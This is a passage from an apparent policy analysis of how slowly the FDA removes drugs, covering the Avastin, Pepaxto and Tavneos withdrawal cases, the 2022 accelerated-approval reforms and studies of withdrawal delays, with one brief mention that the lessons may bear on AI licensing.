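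Other opponents argued about who should decide. A project of the Abigail Alliance, which campaigns for access to experimental drugs, said the choice belonged to "a woman and her doctor". Commissioner Margaret Hamburg answered that "withdrawal here is the essential counterpart to accelerated approval". FDA had accepted the risk of approving drugs that later proved useless, and it could justify that risk only if it removed them. Carpenter argued similarly in Silverman's *Avastin FDA were both on trial* (2011) that an approval nobody can reverse isn't provisional. In Vivo Blog's *Avastin decision bad for Genentech but* (2011) went further and doubted that reviewers would approve drugs on early evidence if removing them took "an act of God". That reluctance would hurt future patients who wanted early access, but the blog was predicting how reviewers would behave and offered no evidence of how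 they do.

Genentech had accused the committee of bias. Carpenter thought a new panel would have been more credible, but he also thought that replacing members because a company complained would set a disturbing precedent. The committee voted 6 to 0 against Genentech on each of four questions, and Hamburg withdrew approval of Avastin for breast cancer on 18 November 2011.

The Avastin case took 337 days from proposal to decision, compared with 913 for Makena under almost the same rules. According to FDA's hearing notice in the Federal Register, the agency kept CDER's staff apart from the officials deciding the case, although its regulations did not require this. Separating the staff who argue for withdrawal from the officials who decide therefore doesn't have to make a case slow.

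### What doctors and insurers did

Once a drug is on sale for one disease, American doctors can prescribe it for others, which is called off-label use. Genentech estimated that about 9,000 breast cancer patients had received Avastin this way before the 2008 approval. Hamburg's decision removed breast cancer from the label, but doctors could still prescribe the drug for it. Patients' access now depended largely on who would pay. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* gives the price as about $88,000 a year.

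Medicare kept paying for Avastin. The National Comprehensive Cancer Network, whose guidelines many insurers follow, voted 24 to 0 with one abstention to keep recommending the drug with paclitaxel. Nine of the 27 members of its breast cancer panel received financial support from Genentech, though Vitry and colleagues could not say whether this affected the vote. Blue Shield of California became the first large insurer to announce that it would stop paying, about three months after the hearing.

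Vitry and colleagues cite a study of 122 American cancer practices in which use of Avastin for breast cancer fell by 37% between May and November 2010, before CDER had issued its proposal. By the eve of Hamburg's decision, it had fallen by 63%. No change in guidelines or insurance coverage explained the drop, so the new trial results and the committee's vote probably caused most of it.

Doctors were still divided about the remaining use. In an international survey of 564 health professionals in late 2010, about half said they would prescribe Avastin off-label if FDA cancelled the approval. Later research supported Hamburg's reading of the evidence. *Efficacy and Safety of Bevacizumab Combined with Chemotherapy* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2015) pooled the trials available by July 2015 and again found slower progression but no gain in survival. The network's guidelines still included the combination.

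Genentech also announced that it would start a new trial with paclitaxel despite losing the approval. It had made such a trial part of its case for keeping the approval, but it evidently didn't think further research depended on it. Covis, by contrast, later argued that Makena needed to stay on sale during further research.

### What Congress changed in December 2022

The amendments became law on 29 December 2022 as part of a spending act. They changed the rules at both ends of an accelerated approval:

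- FDA may require a confirmatory trial to be under way before approval, or to start within a set time afterwards.
- FDA must set the conditions for the trial by the date of approval. According to the U.S. Code, these can include the protocol, enrolment targets and a target completion date.
- The sponsor must report on the trial's progress every 180 days until the trial ends.
- If FDA wants to withdraw the approval, it no longer has to hold a public hearing before an advisory committee.

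The law had allowed "expedited procedures" for withdrawal since 1997, but the hearing came from FDA's older regulations. FDA's *Final Decision on the Proposal to Withdraw Approval of Pepaxto* (2024) describes the new steps. CDER sends the sponsor a notice explaining the proposal, and the sponsor may appeal in writing and meet the Commissioner or a designee. The designee must not have worked on the proposal and must not report to anyone who did. The public can comment, and FDA must publish a summary of the comments with its response. The sponsor can require FDA to consult an advisory committee only if FDA has not already consulted one on the same issues.

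The amendments set no deadline for the final decision, and withdrawal remains at FDA's discretion even when the confirmatory trial has failed. In 1997 the statute referred to evidence that a drug "is not safe or effective". It now refers to evidence that a drug "is not shown to be safe or effective", which is easier for CDER to satisfy. FDA's regulations already used this wording before the statute changed.

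Before FDA had explicit power to do so, it had begun asking some companies to start confirmatory trials early, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA’s new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. It set out its plans for the new powers in two draft guidance documents. In the December 2024 draft, which covered the general rules and the withdrawal process, FDA said it would not consider accelerated approval if an adequate confirmatory trial wasn't feasible, according to RAPS's *Accelerated approval FDA revises guidance*. Ropes & Gray's *FDA issues draft guidance describing when a confirmatory trial of a drug* (2025) adds that FDA said it generally intended to require trials to be under way before approval.

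The January 2025 draft explained what it means for a confirmatory trial to be "underway". Conti (2025) reports in *For the first time, FDA explains how it plans to implement* that the criteria include detailed plans and the enrolment of participants. Sponsors should agree on the confirmatory trial's design with FDA soon after their mid-stage trials and propose benchmarks for its progress before they apply for approval, according to Fierce Pharma's *FDA looks to clarify confirmatory trial mandate for accelerated approvals*. For some rare diseases, longer follow-up of an earlier trial may be enough. In May 2026, the web page for FDA's *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway* (2025) still listed it as a draft.

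Makena's confirmatory trial began in 2009, more than a year before approval, but did not produce results until eight years after approval, so an early start was not enough. Avastin's trials also began before approval, but they produced results within 21 months of it. Enrolment targets and regular progress reports might have exposed Makena's problem much sooner, if FDA had been prepared to act on them.

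### Pepaxto and the OCEAN trial

Pepaxto (melphalan flufenamide) is a chemotherapy drug made by the Swedish company Oncopeptides. FDA granted it accelerated approval on 26 February 2021 for patients with multiple myeloma who had already had at least four lines of treatment and whose cancer resisted three classes of drug. The supporting trial had no comparison group. Of the 97 patients assessed for the approval, 23.7% responded to the drug, and their responses lasted a median of 4.2 months.

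Oncopeptides sent FDA the first results of the confirmatory trial, OCEAN, ten weeks later. The trial had randomly assigned 495 patients to Pepaxto or to pomalidomide, an established myeloma drug, each combined with the steroid dexamethasone. The patients had received two to four earlier treatments, so most were at an earlier stage of treatment than those Pepaxto was approved to treat.

| Outcome | Pepaxto | Pomalidomide | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
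|---|---|---|---|
| Median progression-free survival | 6.9 months | 4.9 months | 0.82 (0.66 to 1.01) |
| Median survival | 19.7 months | 25.0 months | 1.10 (0.85 to 1.44) |
| Median survival gap with nearly three years' follow-up | 3.8 months shorter | | 1.14 (0.91 to 1.42) |

CDER acknowledged that the five-month gap in survival was not statistically significant. The first confidence interval ranged from a 15% lower death rate on Pepaxto to a 44% higher one. But the gap persisted with longer follow-up, and CDER had a plausible explanation for it. Pepaxto damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and CDER thought this might leave patients less able to tolerate their next treatment. The excess deaths came mainly more than 60 days after patients' last dose, which fits that explanation.

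Oncopeptides argued that OCEAN had succeeded. The company reassessed 29 patients on pomalidomide whose apparent progression doctors had not confirmed, and counted their cancers as having progressed. This changed the hazard ratio for progression from 0.82 to 0.79 and the p-value from 0.064 to 0.032, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The analysis plan the company had agreed with CDER did not include this step. The estimated benefit stayed at about two months, and the survival result did not improve. Even if FDA had accepted the new analysis, Pepaxto would have delayed progression by about two months while possibly shortening patients' lives.

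FDA halted enrolment in Pepaxto trials in July 2021 through a partial clinical hold and warned doctors and patients about the deaths. It scheduled an advisory committee meeting for 28 October. Six days before the meeting, Oncopeptides stopped US marketing and asked FDA to withdraw the approval, so CDER cancelled the meeting. On 13 January 2022 the company took back its request. CDER had to reschedule the meeting, which took place in September 2022, almost 11 months later than planned. The committee voted 14 to 2 that Pepaxto's benefits did not outweigh its risks.

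In December 2022, FDA asked Oncopeptides to withdraw Pepaxto's approval, according to Targeted Oncology's *FDA revokes melphalan flufenamide approval citing efficacy safety concerns*. CDER opened a formal case on 7 July 2023. Oncopeptides appealed on 4 August, and the Commissioner chose Peter Marks, the director of CBER, to decide.

After an online meeting with both sides on 2 October, Marks asked for more data on one of the groups that the company said had benefited, patients aged 75 or over who had never had a stem cell transplant. Those on Pepaxto had lived about four months longer than those on pomalidomide. But the group had only 70 patients, and those on pomalidomide had been sicker from the start. They had typically had three earlier treatments, compared with two for those on Pepaxto, and 46% had high-risk genetic changes in their cancer, compared with 27%. Marks concluded that these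 differences could explain the apparent benefit. He also rejected the company's request to keep the approval during further studies, citing Hamburg's decision on Avastin, and withdrew the approval on 23 February 2024.

### How much the reform sped up the Pepaxto case

| Stage | Avastin, old procedure | Pepaxto, new procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmatory results to CDER's notice | 395 days | 791 days |
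| Notice to hearing or meeting | 194 days | 87 days |
| Hearing or meeting to decision | 143 days | 144 days |
| Notice to decision | 337 days | 231 days |

Pepaxto's case took 106 fewer days from notice to decision than Avastin's. The entire difference arose before the hearing or meeting, where the reform should save time. The old procedure required a public hearing before an advisory committee, even though CDER had already consulted one about Avastin. For Pepaxto, the committee's September 2022 vote was enough, and an online meeting replaced the hearing.

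However, the halt in sales also made the case easier. Oncopeptides had no US revenue to protect by drawing out the proceedings, and it filed its appeal within 28 days. Few patients stood to lose a treatment they were taking. FDA received only four comments, three in favour of keeping the drug, compared with about 450 submissions on Avastin. Patients also had newer options. In OncLive's *FDA confirms decision to withdraw melphalan flufenamide approval in multiple myeloma*, a myeloma specialist said the withdrawal would probably make little difference.

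Avastin is a useful check on both explanations. Financial analysts estimated that losing the breast cancer use could cost Genentech nearly $1 billion in sales, and thousands of women were taking the drug, yet FDA decided the case in 11 months under the old rules. The Avastin and Makena cases followed almost the same procedure but differed in length by 576 days, more than five times the gap between Avastin and Pepaxto. The reform probably shortened Pepaxto's case by some weeks or months, but how officials managed a case could matter far more. Pepaxto's case doesn't show how the new procedure would work against a sponsor that was still selling its drug and wanted to delay.

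The reform also did not shorten the 791 days between OCEAN's first results and CDER's notice. Oncopeptides' reversal accounts for much of that time, but CDER took another 288 days after the committee's vote to open the case. CDER had little reason to hurry because Pepaxto was off the market. If Oncopeptides had kept selling the drug, patients could have continued taking it throughout those two years, because the faster procedure begins only when CDER sends its notice.

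## Tavneos: the same drug before US and European regulators in 2026

Makena, Avastin and Pepaxto lost their accelerated approvals because later trials failed to confirm a benefit. Tavneos has an ordinary approval, and CDER's case against it concerns the original trial. CDER alleges that the drug's developer changed the trial's result after seeing that it had failed, and hid this from FDA. European regulators looked into the same trial and revoked the drug's authorisation within about six months. CDER had reached its conclusion first, but Tavneos was apparently still on sale in the United States in early December 2026.

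### The drug and its approval

Tavneos (avacopan) treats severe ANCA-associated vasculitis, a group of rare diseases in which the immune system attacks small blood vessels. These diseases can destroy the kidneys or cause bleeding in the lungs, and without treatment they kill most patients within a year. Doctors usually suppress the immune system with rituximab or cyclophosphamide and add steroids such as prednisone. Steroids can cause diabetes, fractures and depression, so a drug that let patients take less of them would be valuable.

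ChemoCentryx, the small company that developed Tavneos, tested it in ADVOCATE, a trial of 331 patients. All the patients received rituximab or cyclophosphamide. Half also took Tavneos, and the other half took prednisone in gradually decreasing doses. Specialists who didn't know which treatment a patient was on judged whether the patient was in remission at week 26 and whether the remission had lasted to week 52. Patients counted as in remission if they had no active vasculitis and had taken no steroids for it in the previous four weeks. They could take steroids for other reasons, such as an allergic reaction.

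In 2016 FDA told ChemoCentryx that it would consider approval only if Tavneos beat prednisone at week 52. ChemoCentryx reported that it had, but FDA's advisory committee voted only 10 to 8 in favour of the drug, and CDER's primary reviewers recommended against approval. Their superiors overruled them, partly because the disease is rare and dangerous and partly because of the week-52 result. FDA approved Tavneos on 7 October 2021. Amgen bought ChemoCentryx a year later for $3.7 billion, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

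### How nine patients changed the result

In a Federal Register notice, CDER reconstructed the events of November 2019, largely from records that Amgen supplied. On 5 November the contractor running the trial locked the database, which is meant to prevent further changes, and revealed who had received which treatment. ChemoCentryx's chief medical officer got the results three days later. The week-52 comparison had a p-value of 0.1025, above the usual threshold of 0.05. If Tavneos were no better than prednisone, chance would produce a difference that large about one time in ten.

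The next day the chief medical officer wrote, "We cannot afford to miss a superiority outcome here", and asked colleagues to verify the result. By 12 November the contractor had checked the data and found no errors, and an outside statistician had validated the analysis. The company's director of biostatistics then searched the unblinded data for patients who had no active vasculitis and had recently taken steroids, and whom the specialists had judged not to be in remission. The two executives chose nine patients for reassessment. Before sending out the cases, they had the statistician recalculate the result as if five of the Tavneos patients had been in sustained remission, which made it statistically significant.

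The chair of the specialists' committee, who still didn't know which treatment each patient had received, reviewed the nine cases and reclassified those five patients. ChemoCentryx locked the database again on 20 November, and the p-value was 0.0132.

| Group | Patients reviewed again | Changed to remission at week 26 | Changed to sustained remission at week 52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavneos | 6 | 5 | 5 |
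| Prednisone | 3 | 3 | 0 |

Five patients were about 3% of the Tavneos group, so reclassifying them raised its remission rate by about three percentage points. ChemoCentryx told the FDA that the remission rate at week 52 was 12.5 points higher on Tavneos than on prednisone, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.6 to 22.3. Subtracting three points puts the bottom of that interval just below zero, so the result is then consistent with Tavneos being no better than prednisone.

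The executives knew the treatments and the result when they chose the cases, so the review was biased even though the chair didn't know which treatment each patient had received. Specialists who judge hundreds of patients will wrongly count some as failures and others as successes, but the executives looked only for patients wrongly counted as failures. The three prednisone patients also couldn't have affected the week-52 comparison, because two had left the trial early and the third had taken too much steroid to qualify.

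### What ChemoCentryx told FDA

ChemoCentryx left the first analysis out of its application. In December 2020 CDER asked when the company had unblinded the data, because it worried that someone might have chosen the statistical methods after seeing the results. The company answered that it had finalised its plan before "the freeze of the study database, which occurred on 20 November 2019". It didn't mention the earlier freeze on 5 November, or that its staff had seen the results between the two dates. The trial report did disclose minor corrections made to another measure after the database was locked, with the figures before and after.

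FDA learned of the first analysis from a lawsuit. Shareholders had sued ChemoCentryx for fraud in May 2021, and in May 2025 they filed a report by their expert, Marc Walton, describing the reclassifications. CDER asked Amgen for an explanation that July. Amgen confirmed the main facts in August but maintained that the changes were proper. The court had dismissed the shareholders' case a week earlier without addressing Walton's allegations.

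### Liver injuries

CDER also reported 76 cases of liver injury up to October 2024 that Tavneos had possibly or probably caused. Fifty-four patients went to hospital and eight died. In seven cases a biopsy confirmed vanishing bile duct syndrome, in which the small bile ducts inside the liver progressively disappear. When FDA approved Tavneos, it knew the drug could harm the liver but did not expect this syndrome.

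Amgen (2026), in its submission to FDA, gave a later count of 31 reported cases of the syndrome by January 2026. Biopsies had confirmed 15, and nine of those patients had died. Twenty-seven of the 31 cases came from Japan and none from the United States or the European Union. Amgen suggested that genetics or weaker monitoring advice on the Japanese label might explain this. It also said that it had proposed adding the syndrome to the American label in April 2024, and that CDER asked one round of questions and then took no further action on the proposal. CDER warned the public in March 2026.

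As with Makena, CDER argued that the risks of Tavneos were too high without a demonstrated benefit. It did not propose withdrawal on safety grounds. The dispute over the ADVOCATE trial is therefore decisive, since doctors accept serious side effects from other drugs for this disease.

### Amgen's defence and the Duke review

Amgen wants FDA to drop the case. If FDA refuses, Amgen asks for summary judgment in its favour, or for a public hearing before an advisory committee instead of the usual trial-like hearing. It called the silence about the reclassifications "unfortunate" and said it would have handled the matter differently, but denied that anyone had manipulated the data. It says the chair corrected mistakes in how the committee had applied the trial's rules and did not alter any patient's medical data.

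Amgen's best evidence is that the contractor had queried four of the nine patients in October 2019, before anyone was unblinded, and that the chief medical officer had agreed they could count as in remission. But only two of those four were among the five whose reclassification changed the week-52 result. Another of the five had been misrecorded because of a data entry error. Reclassifying a fourth is harder to defend, because the chief medical officer had called that patient a non-responder before seeing the results and changed position afterwards.

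Interpolating between the two p-values suggests that reclassifying two patients would have left the result on the borderline of significance, and reclassifying three would have made it significant. Legitimate corrections alone might therefore have made the result significant, though an equally determined search for mistakes that had favoured Tavneos might have reversed that.

The obvious remedy is to have new specialists judge all 331 patients again without knowing their treatments. Amgen offered such a review in January 2026, but CDER declined to wait for it. Amgen commissioned it anyway from the Duke Clinical Research Institute, part of Duke University's medical school.

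| Analysis of week 52 | Advantage of Tavneos, percentage points (95% interval) | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| First analysis, November 2019 | Not given in CDER's notice | 0.1025 |
| After reclassification, November 2019 | 12.5 (2.6 to 22.3) | 0.0132 |
| Duke review, 2026 | 9.8 (−0.3 to 19.9) | 0.056 |

The Duke review narrowly missed the standard that FDA had set in 2016. Amgen reported a p-value of 0.0282 against a one-sided threshold of 0.025, which is equivalent to 0.056 against a two-sided threshold of 0.05. CDER had argued in advance that no new review could save the trial, because each further analysis adds another chance of a false positive. Amgen's statistician replied that this concern doesn't apply to a fresh, blinded judgement under the original rules. The reply is partly persuasive, because the Duke specialists reassessed every patient, but Amgen ordered the review knowing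 that the first result had fallen short.

Amgen emphasised instead that the Duke review showed Tavneos to be "non-inferior", meaning not much worse than prednisone, while patients on it took over 80% less steroid. If that is right, Tavneos could be useful without beating prednisone. But everyone in ADVOCATE also took rituximab or cyclophosphamide, which can produce remission on their own, so similar remission rates might mean that Tavneos replaced prednisone successfully or that neither added much. Much of the difference in steroid use came from the trial's design, which gave prednisone to the comparison group.

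Studies of routine care don't settle the matter either. In one analysis of insurance claims that Amgen cited, patients on Tavneos had 19% fewer relapses, but the estimate's uncertainty ranged from 41% fewer to 13% more. A new randomised trial could help, but the one FDA required at approval had enrolled only 21 of its planned 300 patients.

### Why a false statement differs from a failed trial

When a confirmatory trial fails, the regulator and the sponsor usually accept the data and argue about what the results mean for patients. The sponsor can propose a narrower use or another study, as Covis did for Makena. CDER's effectiveness case against Tavneos is partly this kind of dispute, and Amgen can respond with the Duke review and other new evidence.

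The charge that the application contained an untrue statement of material fact depends on what ChemoCentryx told FDA in 2020 and whether it mattered to the approval, so new evidence can't answer it. If the charge holds, FDA must withdraw Tavneos even if the drug works. Withdrawal would also penalize people who had no part in the deception. Amgen says it learned of the reclassifications only through the shareholders' lawsuit, after it had bought ChemoCentryx, and patients could lose a drug that may help them.

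CDER justified this severity by arguing that a company would have little to lose by deceiving FDA if it could keep selling its drug after being caught and then try again with the same data. That concern hardly arises when an honest trial has a disappointing result. Deception is also harder to detect than a disappointing result. Sponsors have to report the results of confirmatory trials, but FDA might never have learned of the first ADVOCATE analysis if shareholders hadn't sued.

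CDER probably bears the burden of proof on this charge, unlike on effectiveness. Amgen argues that leaving something out is different from saying something false, and that no rule required ChemoCentryx to disclose the first analysis. The second argument looks weak, because FDA regulations require an application to include the statistical analyses of its trials and any other pertinent information. On the first, CDER can point to December 2020, when ChemoCentryx answered a question about unblinding dates by describing one freeze, although there had been two.

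Amgen also disputes that the result was decisive for the approval, because the officials who approved Tavneos cited the lack of good treatments and an apparent reduction in relapses as well. But FDA had made superiority at week 52 a condition of considering the drug, so CDER's argument is probably stronger.

When CDER first asked Amgen to withdraw Tavneos, on 16 January 2026, it cited only a lack of evidence that the drug was effective. It added the charge of untrue statements after Amgen refused. Amgen suggested that the charge was an afterthought, since CDER already had the same information in January. CDER may equally have seen no need to accuse anyone of falsehood while a voluntary withdrawal was possible.

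### Patients and specialists

About 3,500 Americans were taking Tavneos in February 2026, by Amgen's count. International treatment guidelines include the drug, but they were written before the allegations became widely known. Lindsay Lally, a rheumatologist at the Hospital for Special Surgery in New York, said in a declaration for Amgen that Tavneos can control the disease comparably while sparing patients months of steroids. But Amgen chose its witnesses, and specialists had been divided since the committee's 10 to 8 vote in 2021.

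*The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted its paper on the ADVOCATE trial on 29 June 2026, according to Health Canada's *TAVNEOS (avacopan)*. The charity Vasculitis UK worked with the British health service on guidance for doctors in case the drug was withdrawn, Wexler reported in August in *UK advocates prepare for potential withdrawal of AAV therapy*.

### Revocation in Europe

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) announced its own review on 30 January 2026, according to a press release quoted on a law firm's page, *Tavneos Lawsuits for Drug Injury After Possible Tavneos Recall*. On 25 June, its committee on human medicines recommended revoking the drug's authorisation (EMA, *Tavneos*). The committee found that the trial data were "incorrect and misleading" and that later evidence couldn't replace them, according to pharmaphorum's *EMA advisors say CSL's Tavneos should be pulled from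 sale*.

The European Commission, which makes the binding decision, revoked the authorisation in early August (Kansteiner, 2026, *Tavneos trial flagged for 'serious breaches' of protocol as EU regulators dissect*).

| Step | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry begins | 23 July 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| Scientific staff or committee conclude against the drug | 27 April 2026, in CDER's formal proposal | 25 June 2026 |
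| Binding decision | None reported by early December 2026 | Early August 2026 |

CDER published its conclusion 59 days before the European committee did, so slower scientific review doesn't explain the gap. The legal tests don't explain it either. The Commission acted under a provision for medicines whose balance of benefit and risk is no longer favourable (Geddes 2026, *Tavneos*), and CDER's effectiveness ground is no harder to meet.

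Procedure explains part of the difference. The European committee sent its conclusion to the European Commission, which decided within about six weeks. CDER's conclusion only opened a case. Under the original timetable, Amgen had until 29 June to submit evidence, but it filed its main submission on 23 July. Even the original deadline fell four days after the European committee finished. FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS* notes that the drug stays on the market until the FDA Commissioner decides, unless Amgen removes it.

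The companies also responded differently. Vifor and CSL, which market Tavneos in Europe, said they would respect the outcome and implement it in full, according to Fierce Pharma's *Europe's CHMP reverses endorsement of Tavneos as Amgen FDA hearing looms*. Amgen refused CDER's request to withdraw the drug. If it had agreed in January, Tavneos would have left the American market before the European review had properly started. But Amgen refused partly because the American procedure let it keep selling the drug if it did.

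Britain and Canada, under their own procedures, also moved faster than the United States. MHRA (2026) barred new patients from starting Tavneos from 1 September and planned to revoke the authorisation on 1 March 2027, giving existing patients six months to change treatment. In November Health Canada announced that Tavneos would leave the market, but that existing patients would be supplied until 22 May 2027. Vifor held the Canadian authorisation and helped draw up the transition plan. Because these regulators dealt with a cooperative company, their speed doesn't show how they would have fared against Amgen.

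Turnover at FDA may have caused further delay. Tracy Beth Høeg, the acting CDER director who had asked Amgen to withdraw the drug, left in May 2026, around the same time as Commissioner Makary. In November the White House withdrew its nominee for commissioner, according to RAPS's *This Week at FDA*. On 1 December, Gardner (2026) reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* that some analysts expected FDA to have no full-time chief for the rest of President Trump's term. An acting commissioner can still decide such a case or delegate it, as happened with Makena, so the vacancy doesn't fully explain the wait.

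By 5 December 2026, 222 days after CDER's proposal, no ruling on Amgen's request had been reported. If FDA grants the advisory committee hearing that Amgen wants, it will still have to hold the hearing and make a final decision. Those steps took another 596 days in the Makena case.

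## Why removal is slower than refusal

One likely reason removal takes longer than refusal is that a company can keep selling an approved drug while it contests the withdrawal, so it earns money from delay. When the FDA refuses a new drug, the company has nothing to sell during the dispute, and delay costs it money. The drug cases suggest at least five other reasons, only some of which would apply to an AI licence.

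### Withdrawals across many drugs

In the largest study, *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016) searched regulators' websites, World Health Organization lists and medical textbooks for medicines withdrawn in any country because of side effects. For each of the 462 medicines, they recorded the year of its launch, of the first published report of the side effect, and of the first withdrawal anywhere.

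The median gap between the first report and the first withdrawal was six years, and about a quarter of the products took 15 years or more. For products launched after 1960, the median was three years. Part of that drop is an artifact of when the study's data end. The last withdrawals date from 2013, so a drug launched in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within eight years.

Some of the six-year delay was unavoidable. The first report is often one doctor's account of one patient, and a regulator that withdrew drugs on that basis would remove many good ones. But regulators and companies seldom got much better evidence by waiting. Case reports were still the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals, while randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 7%.

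Onakpoya and colleagues also found that side effects discovered sooner after launch did not lead to quicker action. Over the decades, the first reports have come earlier in a drug's life, which has brought withdrawals forward too, but the time from report to withdrawal has not consistently shortened for drugs launched after 1960. Countries also disagreed about which drugs to remove. Only 9% of the products left the market worldwide, and 39% left it in a single country.

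For drugs that turn out not to work, the best evidence comes from cancer drugs. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, looked for every cancer drug with an accelerated approval whose confirmatory trial had missed its main goal, or whose maker had withdrawn it without completing the trial. They found 18 approved uses of 10 drugs. By July 2021, the makers had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of the uses and FDA had revoked one, Avastin for breast cancer. The other six were still on the label. Withdrawal took a median of 1.6 years from the negative trial result, with a range from three months to almost four years.

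In the ten most recent of these cases, FDA got most of the withdrawals by asking the makers, who gave up four uses at its request. FDA took the other six to an advisory committee in April 2021. The committee voted to withdraw two, and the makers had withdrawn both by July. The four that the committee supported stayed on the market. None of the ten had a formal withdrawal hearing.

Tibau, Cliff and colleagues (2025), in *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval*, followed a larger group of 167 cancer drug uses that FDA approved between 1992 and 2022. By August 2024, FDA had converted 102 to regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn and 34 were still pending. The median time from approval was 3.8 years to withdrawal and 3.1 years to conversion. Of the 31 withdrawals, 24 came in the previous five years. *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer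 drugs supported by single-arm trials* (2026) also counts 31 withdrawn uses a year later, so the recent rise in withdrawals may have ended.

Outside cancer, withdrawals for lack of benefit have been much rarer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications* (2022) covers 57 uses approved from 1992 to 2018. One in five of their confirmatory trials failed to meet the FDA's requirements, but only one use was withdrawn for lack of evidence that it worked. That withdrawal took 11 years and 4 months.

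### Follow-up studies that run late

A drug can't fail a confirmatory trial until the trial is finished, so late trials can delay its removal. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a study by the US health department's inspector general, reports that FDA's drug center granted 278 accelerated approvals between 1992 and 2021. In May 2022, 104 of these still had incomplete trials, and 35 of the 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four were between 5 and almost 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials.

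The problem extends beyond accelerated approval. In September 2026, Hilzenrath analysed FDA's records for KFF Health News in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* and found hundreds of follow-up studies of drugs and medical devices running behind schedule. FDA had ordered one of them, the Tavneos safety study, partly to find out whether the drug damaged the liver, but reports of liver damage arrived long before any results.

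Other counts are more reassuring. FDA told Congress that most companies met their obligations in fiscal year 2024 (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule*). In July 2026, RAPS reported on a study of drugs approved between 2016 and 2023, which found that companies had completed 76 of 88 required or promised trials by the end of 2023. These findings don't contradict Hilzenrath's, since hundreds of studies can be late while most are on time.

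FDA's long-run figures count studies as closed even when FDA let companies drop them. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments* tracks 1,636 studies that were open in September 2007, and only 34 were still open in late 2024. But CDER, which was responsible for 1,553 of the studies, released companies from 406 of them, about a quarter.

Which studies are late also matters more than the average, because evidence tends to come last for the drugs that most need checking. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (2025) examined the 102 cancer uses that FDA eventually confirmed. Those with little benefit or with safety concerns at the time of approval took longer to confirm.

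### Ten disputes side by side

Well-known disputes are a biased sample of removals. Only one of the 18 failed cancer uses went through a contested withdrawal. Companies usually withdraw products quietly, often for reasons that are hard to classify. The maker of tositumomab, a lymphoma drug, cited a lack of demand when it withdrew it from the US market, but it had also never completed the confirmatory trial. Onakpoya and colleagues excluded 75 products withdrawn for commercial reasons, though some of their makers may also have expected trouble. *US postmarketed drug removals* (2026) points out that the US lacked a comprehensive, up-to-date list of withdrawn and discontinued drugs.

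The cases below therefore overstate how often companies fight. They are still useful for testing explanations, because they are the ones with detailed dates.

| Product | Ground | Users | Alternatives | Who acted | Warning to action | Proposal to effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenformin, 1977 | Lactic acidosis | About 370,000 | Insulin, diet | Secretary | 9 months | 184 days |
| Rezulin, 2000 | Liver failure | People with diabetes | Other diabetes drugs | Maker, at FDA's request | 27 months | No formal case |
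| Lotronex, 2000 | Bowel injury | Women with irritable bowel syndrome | Few in severe cases | Maker | Under a year | No formal case |
| Vioxx, 2004 | Heart attacks | About 2 million | Older painkillers | Maker | 54 months | No formal case |
| Avastin for breast cancer, 2011 | Benefit too small | About 17,000 | Chemotherapy alone | FDA | 13 months | 337 days |
| Makena, 2023 | No benefit shown | At least 66,260 on Medicaid over three years | None approved | FDA | 19 months | 913 days |
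| Pepaxto, 2024 | Possible shorter survival | Few, as US sales had stopped | Other myeloma drugs | FDA | 26 months | 231 days |
| Elevidys, 2025 | Liver failure | Boys with Duchenne | No similar gene therapy | Maker, at FDA's request | 15 days | 4 days |
| Ixchiq, 2025 | Serious reactions | About 23,000 US doses | Avoiding bites, other vaccines | CBER director | 3 months | 1 day |
| Tavneos, 2026 | Unreliable trial | About 3,500 | Steroids | CDER has proposed withdrawal | 9 months | 222 days so far |

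"Action" means a formal proposal (for phenformin, the petition to the Secretary), an emergency order, a request to stop or the maker's own removal of the product. Which event counts as the "warning" is a matter of judgement. For Avastin, Makena and Pepaxto, it is the arrival of the confirmatory results. For Vioxx it is the VIGOR trial, for phenformin the advisory committee's vote, for Rezulin the withdrawal in Britain, for Lotronex the approval itself, for Elevidys the report of the third death, for Ixchiq the recommended pause, and for Tavneos CDER's first questions to Amgen. Other choices would change the numbers a lot. For example, counting Vioxx from its April 2002 label change would cut the delay from 54 months to 29.

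Removals for danger took effect much faster than removals for lack of benefit. That makes sense, since more people die during a delay when the drug itself is lethal. But the dangerous drugs were also removed by quicker routes, either an emergency order or the maker's decision, while the others went through the withdrawal procedure. The table can't show how quickly FDA would have removed Makena if it could have used an emergency order.

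### Evidence that arrives late

Makena's approval lasted 4,445 days, from February 2011 to April 2023. Two-thirds of that time passed before the confirmatory trial produced a result. The contested case, which got most of the attention, took a fifth, and CDER took the rest to propose withdrawal. On these figures, an earlier trial would have saved far more time than a quicker hearing.

Removal differs most clearly from refusal when a company is slow to produce evidence. A drug with accelerated approval stays on the market during the delay, while a new applicant's drug has to wait. Researchers quoted by HCPLive wrote that manufacturers "face few consequences for delays".

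Tibau and colleagues found that, among withdrawn uses, the median time to withdrawal was 3.8 years when the confirmatory trial had begun by the time of approval and 7.3 years when it had not. The difference is about what one would expect, but it comes from only 31 withdrawals and the ranges overlap heavily, so it is weak evidence that an early start would halve the wait. Makena's withdrawal was slow even though its trial had begun before approval.

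Late evidence explains less of the delay with Vioxx and Tavneos. In both cases the company already had the troubling data, but the regulator did not have it, ask for it or know how to read it.

### The work of building a case

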